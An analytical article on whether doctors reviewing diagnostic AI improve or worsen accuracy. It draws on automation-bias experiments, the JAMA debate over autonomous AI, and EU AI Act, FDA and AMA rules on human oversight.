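Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine despite available evidence that it is wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues divide it into omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and commission errors, in which a person acts on a wrong recommendation. As an example of omission, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* reports that radiologists using older mammography software were more likely to miss abnormalities that the software had missed.

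*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how large the effect can be. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Readers | Correct with a right suggestion | Correct with a wrong suggestion | Overall, if 30% of suggestions are wrong |
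|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 61.7% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64.4% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71.3% |

The last column is calculated from the other two, using the error rate of 12 in 40. At that rate the suggestions alone would be 70% accurate, so only the very experienced readers would do better, and only slightly. Even the inexperienced readers, who accepted most of the wrong suggestions, rejected about a fifth of the right ones. The same reviewer can both over-rely and under-rely on the machine. Experience mainly affected how many errors the readers caught, and made little difference to how many correct suggestions they rejected.

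Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether physicians would notice an AI becoming less accurate. Their 48 participants, 18 of whom were final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They read beforehand that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but the researchers set its accuracy at 90% for the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

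In the first block, participants with the AI's help were right 81.5% of the time, while the AI itself was right 90% of the time. The AI made only one mistake in those ten recordings, so participants must have reversed between 9.5% and 20.6% of its correct answers, depending on how often they caught the mistake. As the AI got worse, they outperformed it but did worse than participants who classified the sounds unaided. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, they caught 58.3% of its mistakes, while random guessing would have caught 50%.

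Half of the participants had to classify each sound themselves before seeing the AI's answer. This technique, called cognitive forcing, is meant to make people question the machine more by having them commit to a view first. But in the last block, those who judged first caught 52.1% of the AI's errors, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Their unaided classifications hadn't become significantly worse over the experiment, which means many of them gave up a correct answer after seeing the AI's.

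Confidence may explain part of this. Participants' confidence in their own judgement fell sooner than their trust in the AI, as though they took the growing disagreement as a sign of their own failure. Only 12.5% mentioned on their own that the AI had become less reliable, and 37.5% did so when asked directly about changes. The last block is hard to interpret, though, because the researchers had also mismatched the sound and the picture. The AI also declined much faster than most real systems would, and the blocks always ran in the same order, so tiredness or practice could have affected the results.

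### Learning from outcomes

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave 223 physicians an unusually good chance to discover an AI's mistakes from what happened to their patients. In two experiments, each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half barely sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, because both groups responded identically.

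In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug was useless. Afterwards the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled barely sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: patients treated | 89.3% | 55.7% | |
| Working drug: effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
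| Useless drug: patients treated | 78.3% | 36.8% | |
| Useless drug: effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

Because the physicians followed the labels, they treated nearly everyone in the first group, so they saw many recoveries but had few untreated patients to compare them with. Doctors could have a similar problem in diagnosis. A patient whom both the machine and the doctor call healthy usually doesn't get a biopsy, so the doctor may never learn that both were wrong.

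Vinas and colleagues fairly point out that deferring to the labels in their study might have been sensible. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, had no medical history, and had no reason to think that the AI was still experimental. This excuses their early decisions more than their final ratings, which they gave after seeing all 60 outcomes. The experiments also concerned treatment, where the doctor's choice affects what happens next. They are therefore more useful for explaining why experience may fail to correct a false belief than for predicting a catch rate in diagnosis.

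### Rare errors and fading skill

Reviewers of a very accurate machine rarely face an error. A radiologist who reviews 50 scans a day from a machine with a 1% error rate will encounter one error every two working days on average. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, that becomes one every 20 working days. Nearly every careful check ends in agreement with the machine, as do most careless ones. Schlicker and colleagues note that watching for malfunctions takes sustained attention, which is especially demanding after a system has performed flawlessly. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that time pressure and complex tasks increase over-reliance, while having to answer for one's decisions reduces it.

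This is a good reason to expect h to fall as machines improve, but the heart-sound experiment can't confirm it, because errors became more common as the experiment went on. The consequences are also milder than they might seem, because a reviewer who stops paying attention and accepts everything also stops reversing correct answers, which moves the system's accuracy towards the machine-alone baseline. Review does the most harm when people still override the machine often but have become bad at choosing when to do it.

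Loss of skill could cause this. Doctors who rely on a machine for years may become worse at reading cases without it. They would then disagree with more of its correct answers and fewer of its wrong ones. Unless they also became more deferential, f would rise as h fell. Schlicker and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, which looked for this loss of skill among endoscopists at several centres.

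That study was observational. If endoscopists find fewer polyps after a hospital introduces AI, they may have lost skill, but their patients may also have changed or their workload may have grown. Randomly assigning endoscopists to work with or without AI for several months would separate these explanations better. Performance without the machine is also only indirect evidence about review, because a reviewer sees the machine's answer, though it matters a great deal when the machine fails. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that making doctors judge first might preserve their skills, although it didn't help them catch errors in the experiment and would take more time.

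### When people do catch the machine's mistakes

De-Arteaga and colleagues found much better judgement among child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. These workers answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide whether the county should investigate. Since August 2016 a program has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on government records about the family. For the highest-risk cases it recommends an investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to overrule it.

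The county later discovered that a technical fault had been feeding the program wrong data. Database queries had returned zeros for some items, such as counts of past events, so the scores displayed for some families were too high or too low. The researchers calculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when disagreeing required a supervisor's approval.

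They could do this because they knew things that the score left out. They had heard the caller describe what was happening to the child, which the program did not use. They could also look at the underlying records, so a worker might have seen a family history that the faulty query had counted as zero. The physicians in the heart-sound experiment had only the recording, pictures of it, and a few basic facts about the patient. When they disagreed with the AI, they had little basis for it except a different impression of the same sound.

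Like Meehl's forecaster who learns about the broken leg, the child-welfare workers had outside information. Such information doesn't guarantee that reviewers will benefit more from a program's predictions. In the chest X-ray experiment, clinical history made the radiologists more accurate, but the program's predictions didn't help them significantly more when they had that history than when they didn't.

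The study is limited evidence for human review. Most of the wrong scores were only slightly wrong, and the researchers judged them against the recalculated score, which is itself only a prediction. Predicting a child's future also differs from diagnosis, where there is usually a fact to find. Most importantly, the reviewers were less likely to follow wrong scores than right ones, which shows that h is higher than f, but review improves accuracy only if h is higher by enough.

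### What a low override rate means

Doctors who almost never override the machine can do little harm to accuracy, which might reassure a hospital, but they can also do little to improve it. If a reviewer accepts every answer, h and f are both zero, and the system is exactly as accurate as the machine alone. The hospital still pays for the reviewer's time, and patients may believe that someone is checking the answers.

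A low override rate also limits how much protection review can offer. If reviewers override a share o of all cases and the machine's error rate is e, the catch rate can't be higher than o/e. For example, if a machine errs on 1% of cases and reviewers override one answer in 1,000, they catch only a tenth of its mistakes even if every override is right. If the machine's error rate then rose to 5% unnoticed and reviewers kept overriding at the same rate, they would catch at most one mistake in 50, and the override rate would look as reassuring as before.

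## The argument for removing the human reviewer and the objections to it

In August 2026, *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association, published a direct challenge to the idea that a doctor should always supervise the machine. Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, argue as follows:

- AI already "rivals or outperforms" physicians at five tasks: getting relevant information from patients, listing the possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease.
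- When AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people and AI working together.
- Doctors who stay involved to correct the AI will therefore tend to make care worse.

Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* reports a prediction that AI able to work without a doctor will probably be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030.

Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, said in an interview (Southwick 2026, *Ezekiel Emanuel*) that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who correct it can introduce errors, and that the better the AI gets, the more likely their corrections are to be wrong. With a machine that accurate, the reviewer from the earlier tables, who catches 60% of the machine's mistakes and reverses 4% of its correct answers, would fix fewer than one mistake per 1,000 cases and reverse about 40 correct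 answers.

Two of the four authors have money at stake. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) notes that Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI and in Curai Health, an online primary-care company whose chief executive is his son, Neal Khosla. A later essay co-written by Vinod Khosla discloses that doctors supervise the AI assistants at Curai, so looser rules on supervision could lower its costs. The oncologist Vinay Prasad replies that most *JAMA* essays come from people who profit from what they recommend. The conflict of interest is a good reason to check the evidence closely, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

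The case for removing the reviewer applies only to tasks on which AI reliably beats doctors. AI that merely rivals physicians isn't consistently better than they are, and in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people who were better than the machine improved on its results when they worked with it.

### Whether AI already beats physicians

Medical Economics summarises several of the studies that Emanuel and colleagues cite. The table also includes two studies from 2026. *Will AI diagnose your next disease?* in the Hindustan Times describes a test on real emergency patients in Boston. The physician Rajiva Gupta mentions a system called MIRA in the same newspaper's *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*.

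| Task | AI | Physicians | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing out a patient's complaints (Google's AMIE, 159 simulated consultations) | 97% rated favourably | 50% | Actors playing patients |
| Naming the right diagnosis first (OpenAI's o3) | 60% of 377 cases | 15.9% of 302 cases | Difficult cases, already written up |
| Exact or very close diagnosis (OpenAI's o1-preview, 76 cases) | 67% | 55% and 50% | Notes on real emergency patients |
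| Diagnosis (MIRA, 311 cases) | 87.8% | 78.1% | Simulated health records |

The gaps are large and appear across several systems. But in three of the rows the information came from a written record, and in the other it came from actors. Some of the comparisons also put the doctors at a disadvantage. In a Microsoft study of 56 difficult cases, AI made the correct diagnosis about four times as often as physicians, who had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

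John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, objects that many of the studies were unblinded simulations and that some contradict the conclusion Emanuel and his co-authors reach, according to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*. Emanuel answers that ChatGPT is less than four years old and that the forecast is for four years from now. That is a reasonable defence of the forecast, but it doesn't support the claim about what AI can already do. He and his co-authors concede that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases. He told Southwick that unsettled questions of regulation, liability and payment hold back real-world studies.

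Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, accepts more of the argument. A reply from Emanuel and Baker-Butler, printed in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026), quotes him agreeing that AI will often beat doctors when it has "a curated set of facts", and that doctors may sometimes get in the way. But he doubted that patients could supply those facts themselves, because they usually don't know which details matter. He cited an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed much less accurately when laypeople described the case than when it read a prepared description.

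Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that the laypeople in that study were describing somebody else's illness. One of them turned "the worst headache of their life" into a "bad headache", which a patient in that much pain would be unlikely to do. The criticism is fair, but the actors who talked to AMIE didn't have the illnesses they described either.

Their better evidence is a study of 461 real patient visits. An AI questioned each patient in an online chat and recommended treatment, and a physician with access to that recommendation then saw the patient. The physicians' recommendations were worse than the AI's. Because the AI gathered its facts from real patients, the study addresses Wachter's doubt more directly than AMIE does. But it didn't measure whether patients recovered, and the physicians may not have read the AI's advice.

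Wachter now expects AI to learn to build an accurate picture of a messy case. Others think this is the hard part. A reader commenting on Prasad's post points out that a human expert has usually assembled and checked a test case before the AI sees it. The reader also describes a real record that listed one patient as both pregnant and due for prostate-cancer screening.

### Better notes without better outcomes

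Accurate decisions may not make patients healthier. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, Ranji argues that hospitals have learned over decades that better scores on individual steps of care don't guarantee better care. His example is a trial in Kenyan primary care.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that trial, which took place at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of Kenya's primary care after a three-year diploma, to work with or without an assistant built on GPT-4o. The assistant read the officer's notes during the consultation and gave advice with a green, yellow or red signal. Officers could ignore the advice.

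Experts reviewed the notes from 2,000 consultations. With the assistant, the odds that an officer had recorded an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. Some of that improvement may come from better note-writing, because officers could copy the assistant's suggestions into their notes.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and being harmed by a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Treatment failed in 2.2% of 4,693 patients with the assistant and 2.0% of 4,654 without it. After adjustment for differences between officers and between clinics, the estimated failure rate was slightly lower with the assistant, but the plausible range ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Agweyu and colleagues designed the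 trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Ranji therefore goes too far when he concludes that the outcome did not improve.

The trial can't test the claim in *JAMA* directly, because an officer made the final decision for every patient. But it contains evidence about how clinicians treat good advice. A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with a red signal and rated 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered 716 of these 1,000 decisions unjustified. Even if those included every case of full acceptance, the panel still faulted officers in at least 521 of the 805 cases where they didn't fully follow the advice.

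Someone who agrees with Emanuel could therefore say that outcomes didn't clearly improve because officers disregarded good advice. Ranji could say that the advice improved the notes without changing what mattered to patients. To separate these explanations, a trial would need a third group in which the AI's recommendation was final. Khosla's later essay calls for such experiments, with AI in control. Tests on written cases can't replace them because they don't show how patients would fare. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* cites one such test from Rwanda, in which models outscored local clinicians by 0.7 to 0.9 points on a five-point scale.

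### Whether a reviewer always makes a better machine worse

The pooled experiments support Emanuel and colleagues on average, but they mostly tested setups in which people could override any of the machine's answers. They provide little evidence about arbitration, or about systems in which people set limits in advance. Gupta describes one such system, UpDoc, which tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. Clinicians choose the targets and limits, so their knowledge shapes the advice without anyone having to override individual answers. The program can also withhold advice or tell the patient to seek help.

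Much depends on whether "consistently better" means better on every kind of case or only on average. Donahue and colleagues show that a doctor who is more accurate on some kinds of case can still improve the results of a machine that is better only on average. The studies in the table report averages, so they can't rule this out. Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge a few recent studies in which physicians did as well as AI or better, including on cases with atypical features and on paroxysmal atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that comes and goes.

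Proponents of removing the human reviewer expect human correction to fail because of deskilling and algorithm aversion. About 75% of studies on aversion have found it, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. Better training might reduce aversion, but doctors would still have to judge when to override the machine, and defenders of human review have few tested designs that help them do so. The evidence is good enough to reject letting a less accurate doctor with the same information override the machine in any case, but not to reject every way of combining the two.

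Emanuel and colleagues also draw an analogy to chess. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. An unaided human last beat an unaided computer in 2005, and by 2017 computers alone had surpassed even the best teams of humans and computers. For some years, a weaker human player could still improve a computer's play, but eventually could not. A doctor's contribution could disappear in the same way on tasks where the machine sees everything the doctor sees, such as reading a single image.

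Diagnosis differs from chess in ways that affect this prediction. Chess players see the whole board, but a patient's record may be incomplete or wrong, and the doctor may know something that isn't in it. The winner of a chess game is also clear, while specialists can disagree about a chest X-ray and a missed cancer may take years to appear. And because a lost game harms nobody, programmers could let computers play without human help as often as they liked, but hospitals can't collect evidence about unsupervised diagnosis so freely.

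### How a study can get the answer wrong

Many studies use a panel of experts as the reference standard. If the panel has the same training as the reviewer, it may also make the same mistakes, and the study will then count a false reversal as a correction. In the running example, where the machine is wrong in 5% of cases, the reviewer corrects 30 answers per 1,000 cases and changes 38 correct answers to wrong ones. Suppose the panel shares the reviewer's mistake in five of those 38 cases and is otherwise always right. The study would report 35 corrections and 33 reversals, which would make review appear helpful even though it increases errors.

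The bias can also favour the machine. Experts who see its answer before judging a case may be swayed by it and count some of the reviewer's valid corrections as errors. Agweyu and colleagues guarded against this in Kenya by hiding the assistant's advice from the panel while its members decided whether treatment had failed.

Missing outcome data usually make the reviewer's dismissals look more accurate than they are. If the reviewer adds a finding, the patient has more tests, which reveal any false alarm, but a patient whose finding is dismissed may go home without a test. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the reviewer who could only dismiss findings removed nine false alarms but also dismissed four real diseases, a net gain of five correct diagnoses. Without follow-up, a hospital would probably record all 13 dismissals as correct.

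Losing track of even a few patients can matter when the outcome is rare. The Kenyan researchers lost track of 61 patients in the assistant's group, which had 102 known treatment failures, and 29 in the other group, which had 94. If the missing patients had failed treatment at the ordinary rate of 2%, they would add only about two failures in total. If a fifth of them had failed, perhaps because some were in hospital and couldn't answer the phone, they would add about 12 failures to the assistant's group and six to the other.

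An overall average can also conceal patients for whom the machine is weak. Suppose that the 5% error rate combines two groups, and that the running reviewer has the same catch rate and false reversal rate in both:

| | Common cases | Unusual cases | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Machine's error rate | 2% | 32% | 5% |
| Errors corrected | 10.8 | 19.2 | 30 |
| Correct answers reversed | 35.3 | 2.7 | 38 |
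| Net change | −24.5 | +16.5 | −8 |

A study that reported only the last column would support dropping the hospital's reviewer. That would help the 900 and harm the 100, who might be patients with a rare disease or from an ethnic group underrepresented in the machine's training data. The reviewer may find unusual cases hard too, in which case dropping the review would harm these patients less.

### Review as insurance

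A reviewer who normally does slight harm might still be worth keeping in case a new scanner or a faulty software update suddenly raises the machine's error rate. The reviewer would then have many more mistakes to correct.

With the 5% machine, the running reviewer loses eight correct diagnoses per 1,000 cases. If a failure pushes the error rate to 40%, the same reviewer corrects 240 mistakes and spoils 24 correct answers, a gain of 216. Let s be the share of all cases that occur during such failures. Review improves accuracy overall if

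216 × s > 8 × (1 − s),

which means that s must be above 8/224, or about 3.6%. For a hospital with a steady flow of patients, that is 13 days a year.

This assumes that the reviewer stays as alert during the failure as before. That may not be true, since few participants in the heart-sound experiment noticed the AI getting worse. If the catch rate falls to 10%, the reviewer corrects only 40 mistakes during the failure and still makes 24 correct answers wrong, a net gain of 16. Failures would then have to cover a third of all cases for review to break even. If the catch rate fell below 6%, review would be harmful even during the failure.

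| Machine's usual error rate | Catch rate during the failure | Usual net change per 1,000 | Net change during the failure | Share of cases that failures must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | −8 | +216 | 3.6% |
| 5% | 10% | −8 | +16 | 33% |
| 1% | 60% | about −34 | +216 | 13% |
| 1% | 10% | about −34 | +16 | 68% |

As the machine improves, a human reviewer kept as a safeguard against machine failures does more harm during normal operation. A better machine may also fail less often, but its accuracy during normal operation doesn't guarantee that.

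Reviewers can also alert a hospital when the machine fails. If they caught 60% of its errors, overrides would jump from 68 to 264 per 1,000 cases during a failure, and the hospital could easily notice and switch the machine off. But if their catch rate fell to 10%, they would correct few of the errors, and the hospital would get no warning because overrides would be at 64 per 1,000, slightly fewer than usual.

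A hospital could look for failures by checking a random sample of the machine's answers. Suppose it handles 1,000 cases a day, establishes the true diagnosis in 20 of them and investigates if the machine got five or more wrong. At the usual 5% error rate, chance alone would trigger an investigation about once a year. If the error rate rose to 40%, the hospital would detect the failure on the first day 95% of the time. If these checks ended each failure within a day, there would have to be more than 13 separate failures a year for full review to improve overall accuracy, and full review would require 50 times as many readings.

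True diagnoses often take weeks to establish, but a hospital can get a faster warning by tracking how often a doctor disagrees with the machine. Suppose the doctor reads the sampled cases without seeing the machine's answers, is right 90% of the time, and makes errors independently of the machine. The two would disagree on about 14% of cases normally and 42% during the failure. In a sample of 50, that is about seven disagreements compared with 21.

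Sampling works less well for failures that affect few patients. If a faulty scanner handles 2% of cases, a daily sample of 20 will include one of its patients only every two or three days. Sampling also doesn't help most of the patients the machine misdiagnoses before anyone notices the failure, many of whom an alert reviewer could have helped. For a sudden, widespread failure, though, sampling provides most of the protection with far less reviewing.

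Emanuel also argues for keeping skilled doctors because a power cut or cyberattack could take the computers offline. Doctors would then have to diagnose without the machine. They could keep that skill by reading some cases themselves, without reviewing all of the machine's answers.

### Reasons that don't depend on accuracy

Whyte told Axios that performing a diagnostic test isn't the whole practice of medicine. Wachter makes a similar point with what he calls the doorman fallacy. According to TecnoAndroid, he notes that luxury buildings still employ doormen to take in parcels, feed pets and listen to complaints, despite the fear that automatic doors would put them out of work. Doctors likewise do work that a count of correct diagnoses leaves out, such as breaking bad news.

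Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that doormen don't kill people, while keeping doctors in the loop will do more harm than good. This reply applies only to doctors who can override the machine. A doctor can explain a diagnosis and help the patient choose a treatment without having the power to change the diagnosis.

It is unclear whether explanations have to come from a doctor. The bioethicist Lantos writes that his doctors treated him with great skill, but that chatbots were better at helping him understand what was going on. Prasad accepts that patients need human comfort, but asks why it has to come from an oncologist when a nurse might provide it better. One patient's experience proves little, but it is reason enough not to assume that doctors explain better.

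Consent is different because a correct diagnosis doesn't settle what the patient should do about it. As Gupta argues, an automated diagnosis doesn't show whether the patient can afford a treatment, tolerate it or even wants it. Someone has to find that out from the patient. The patient may also object to having a machine make the diagnosis, and can reasonably ask for a doctor to make the final decision even if that is slightly less accurate. A hospital that offers this choice should tell patients how much less accurate it is.

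Accountability is the hardest of these reasons to separate from the power to override the machine. *Beyond the Exam* proposes that some clinical decisions should stay under human authority however capable AI becomes, because performing like a physician isn't the same as answering for harm like one. Emanuel himself expects people to forgive a death caused by a machine less readily than one caused by a person. But a doctor could fairly refuse blame for a diagnosis they had no power to change. Giving doctors that power lets them answer for the result, but they will sometimes replace a correct diagnosis with a wrong one. The alternative is to hold the hospital or the manufacturer responsible for letting the machine diagnose alone, since they chose the system and can measure how often it is wrong.

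## What law and professional bodies require of the human reviewer

A hospital that finds its reviewers are lowering accuracy may not be free to remove them. Neither the European Union nor the United States has a general rule that a doctor must decide every case, but both attach conditions to letting a machine work alone. A designer can usually change which cases people see and whether they see the machine's answer before forming their own view, but would find it much harder to justify a system that nobody can stop or overrule.

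### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess the device. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text of the rules on human oversight. The company supplying a high-risk system must enable the people who oversee it to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults and unexpected results;
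- stay aware that they may rely on its output too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- halt it with a stop button or something similar.

The company must do this "as appropriate and proportionate", taking into account the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting.

Nothing in the list requires a person to decide or even look at every case. Article 14 requires this only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on such a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Lawmakers could have written a similar rule for diagnosis. The most natural reading is therefore that a machine may issue diagnoses by itself, as long as trained people monitor it and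 can reverse a particular answer.

Article 14 warns about over-reliance but does not mention under-reliance. This could matter if companies respond with warnings that make reviewers more suspicious of the machine. Suppose such a warning raises the catch rate of the reviewer in the running example from 60% to 70% and their false reversal rate from 4% to 6%. With a machine that errs on 5% of cases, the reviewer now corrects 35 answers per 1,000 and wrongly reverses 57, so the net loss grows from 8 correct diagnoses to 22. The article's broader aim of minimising risks to health gives a company grounds to warn about both over-reliance and under-reliance.

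*Automation bias in the AI Act* also argues that the law puts too much of this duty on the companies that supply AI, because over-reliance depends on the system's design and the context in which people use it. According to Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026), Article 26 does require hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. That minimum is too short for evaluating human review in cancer screening, because a hospital that deleted its logs after six months could no longer tell which dismissals had been mistakes.

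Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions that significantly affect them, with exceptions that include explicit consent. Even patients who have consented can ask for human intervention and contest the result. If an automated diagnosis counts as such a decision, the hospital needs a valid exception and someone who can reconsider the case. That person might review only the cases that patients dispute.

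Article 14 does not yet apply to medical devices. An EU amendment published in July 2026 moved the date for AI in medical devices and laboratory tests from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same new date. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) adds that a company can keep selling a type of system that was lawfully on the market before its date, without meeting the new duties, until it significantly changes the design. In 2029, a hospital could therefore still buy an older program that Article 14 doesn't cover.

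### American rules and machines that work alone

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates diagnostic software as a medical device unless an exemption applies. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets an exemption that Congress passed in 2016 for some software that advises clinicians. According to Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software*, one condition is that the software's purpose includes letting clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations.

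This condition only helps determine which software is exempt from device regulation. It doesn't require anyone to keep a reviewer, and a company can still sell software that fails the condition, subject to the FDA's device rules. Programs that analyse medical images don't qualify for the exemption even if they meet this condition.

The FDA recognises that a clinician may be unable to check a recommendation properly. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that software for time-critical decisions may fail the condition, although the agency hasn't defined "time-critical". The National Law Review reports that the FDA also considers how automated the software is.

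Exempt software can reach patients without the FDA checking how accurate it is. Cognizant gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, which is meant to warn hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In an outside validation study, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis. The FDA had not cleared it, because hospitals used it as decision support. Such software is exempt on the assumption that clinicians can judge its advice for themselves, but nobody has to show how many of its errors they catch.

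Since April 2018, when it authorised IDx-DR, the FDA has allowed some machines to give a result without a clinician's reading. IDx-DR checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes that can cause blindness. A primary-care clinic takes the photographs, and the result is either a referral to an eye specialist or a recommendation to screen again in 12 months.

Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) report the evidence behind that decision in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. The trial recruited 900 people with diabetes at ten primary-care sites. A specialist reading centre established the true diagnosis from more detailed images than the program received. The researchers had set targets in advance of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. These are the results for the 819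 participants with both a diagnosis from the program and one from the reading centre:

| | Program refers the patient | Program gives a negative result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than mild retinopathy | 173 | 25 | 198 |
| Mild or no retinopathy | 65 | 556 | 621 |
| Total | 238 | 581 | 819 |

The FDA reported a sensitivity of 87.4% and a specificity of 89.5% when it announced the authorisation. The program couldn't give a result for another 33 participants. The FDA also ruled out using it on some patients, including those who were pregnant or had already had laser treatment.

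The trial measured the machine's error rate but not the catch rate or false reversal rate of a human reviewer. It therefore shows that the FDA will accept a machine as accurate enough to work alone without proof that a reviewer would make its results less accurate. Each referred patient still sees a specialist, who can correct a false alarm, but the 25 patients with a false negative result had no such protection.

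Later autonomous programs for the same disease include EyeArt, which the FDA cleared in 2020, and AEYE-DS, which it cleared in 2022 and again in 2024 for use with a handheld camera. These clearances don't show that the agency would accept a machine working alone on a broader task, such as finding the cause of a patient's chest pain.

State law may limit how a hospital uses an authorised device. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* reports that California now requires health facilities to ensure that clinicians retain independent judgement when they use clinical AI tools. A hospital there could hardly order its radiologists to accept every answer, though it is less clear how the law applies to a program that no clinician uses to make a decision.

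### The American Medical Association's change of emphasis

On 13 October 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) released a voluntary framework for AI that performs clinical functions. According to a legal summary that Aarathi Kallur co-wrote, its central principle is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". Under the framework, hospitals and clinicians should establish what function the AI performs, what evidence supports it, what it may do and under whose oversight, and who is accountable for the outcome. They should keep reassessing the evidence and the oversight as the technology changes.

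The AMA previously put more weight on keeping AI in a supporting role. Its *AI state advocacy policy priorities* explains that it prefers the term "augmented intelligence" for this reason. A policy it adopted earlier in 2026 would require AI tools for diagnosis or prescribing to work within a physician-led team, according to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*. The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, took a similar position in 2024. Its paper *Artificial Intelligence in the Provision of Health Care* holds that AI should complement clinicians' decision-making, not replace it.

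Under those positions, a machine that outperformed every doctor would remain an assistant, but under the October principle it could be given more authority. The AMA hasn't abandoned its older view, though. Its August framework, which answered the *JAMA* essay only indirectly, still made physicians ultimately responsible for decisions, as TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* describes. It also accepted that doctors need not keep every task they perform today.

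The AMA also maintains the billing codes that American hospitals use, and in this role it has gone further towards accepting autonomous machines. The National Law Review's *American Medical Association's New AI Billing Codes Draw Nursing Opposition* describes a proposal that would let hospitals bill for analyses of scans, laboratory results and heart recordings performed by AI instead of a physician. Nursing organisations object that it would pay for the work of algorithms while bedside nurses still can't bill for theirs.

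The October framework tests only the machine, so a hospital could gather excellent evidence about it and still not know whether the doctor overseeing it helps. If authority should depend on demonstrated performance, that includes the doctor's authority to override the machine.

State medical boards, which license and discipline doctors, may eventually have more influence than the AMA. KFF reports that the boards' national federation began work in October on recommendations for AI that diagnoses or prescribes with little or no direct supervision. Those recommendations won't be binding either, but boards and legislators could adopt them.

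### Whether mandatory oversight protects anyone

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect, and that requiring it helps flawed algorithms gain acceptance. An agency can answer criticism of an algorithm by pointing to the employee who checks its output. If something goes wrong, that employee may take the blame, although others chose and built the system.

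Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the planned oversight works, before adopting the algorithm. The public could then review that justification.

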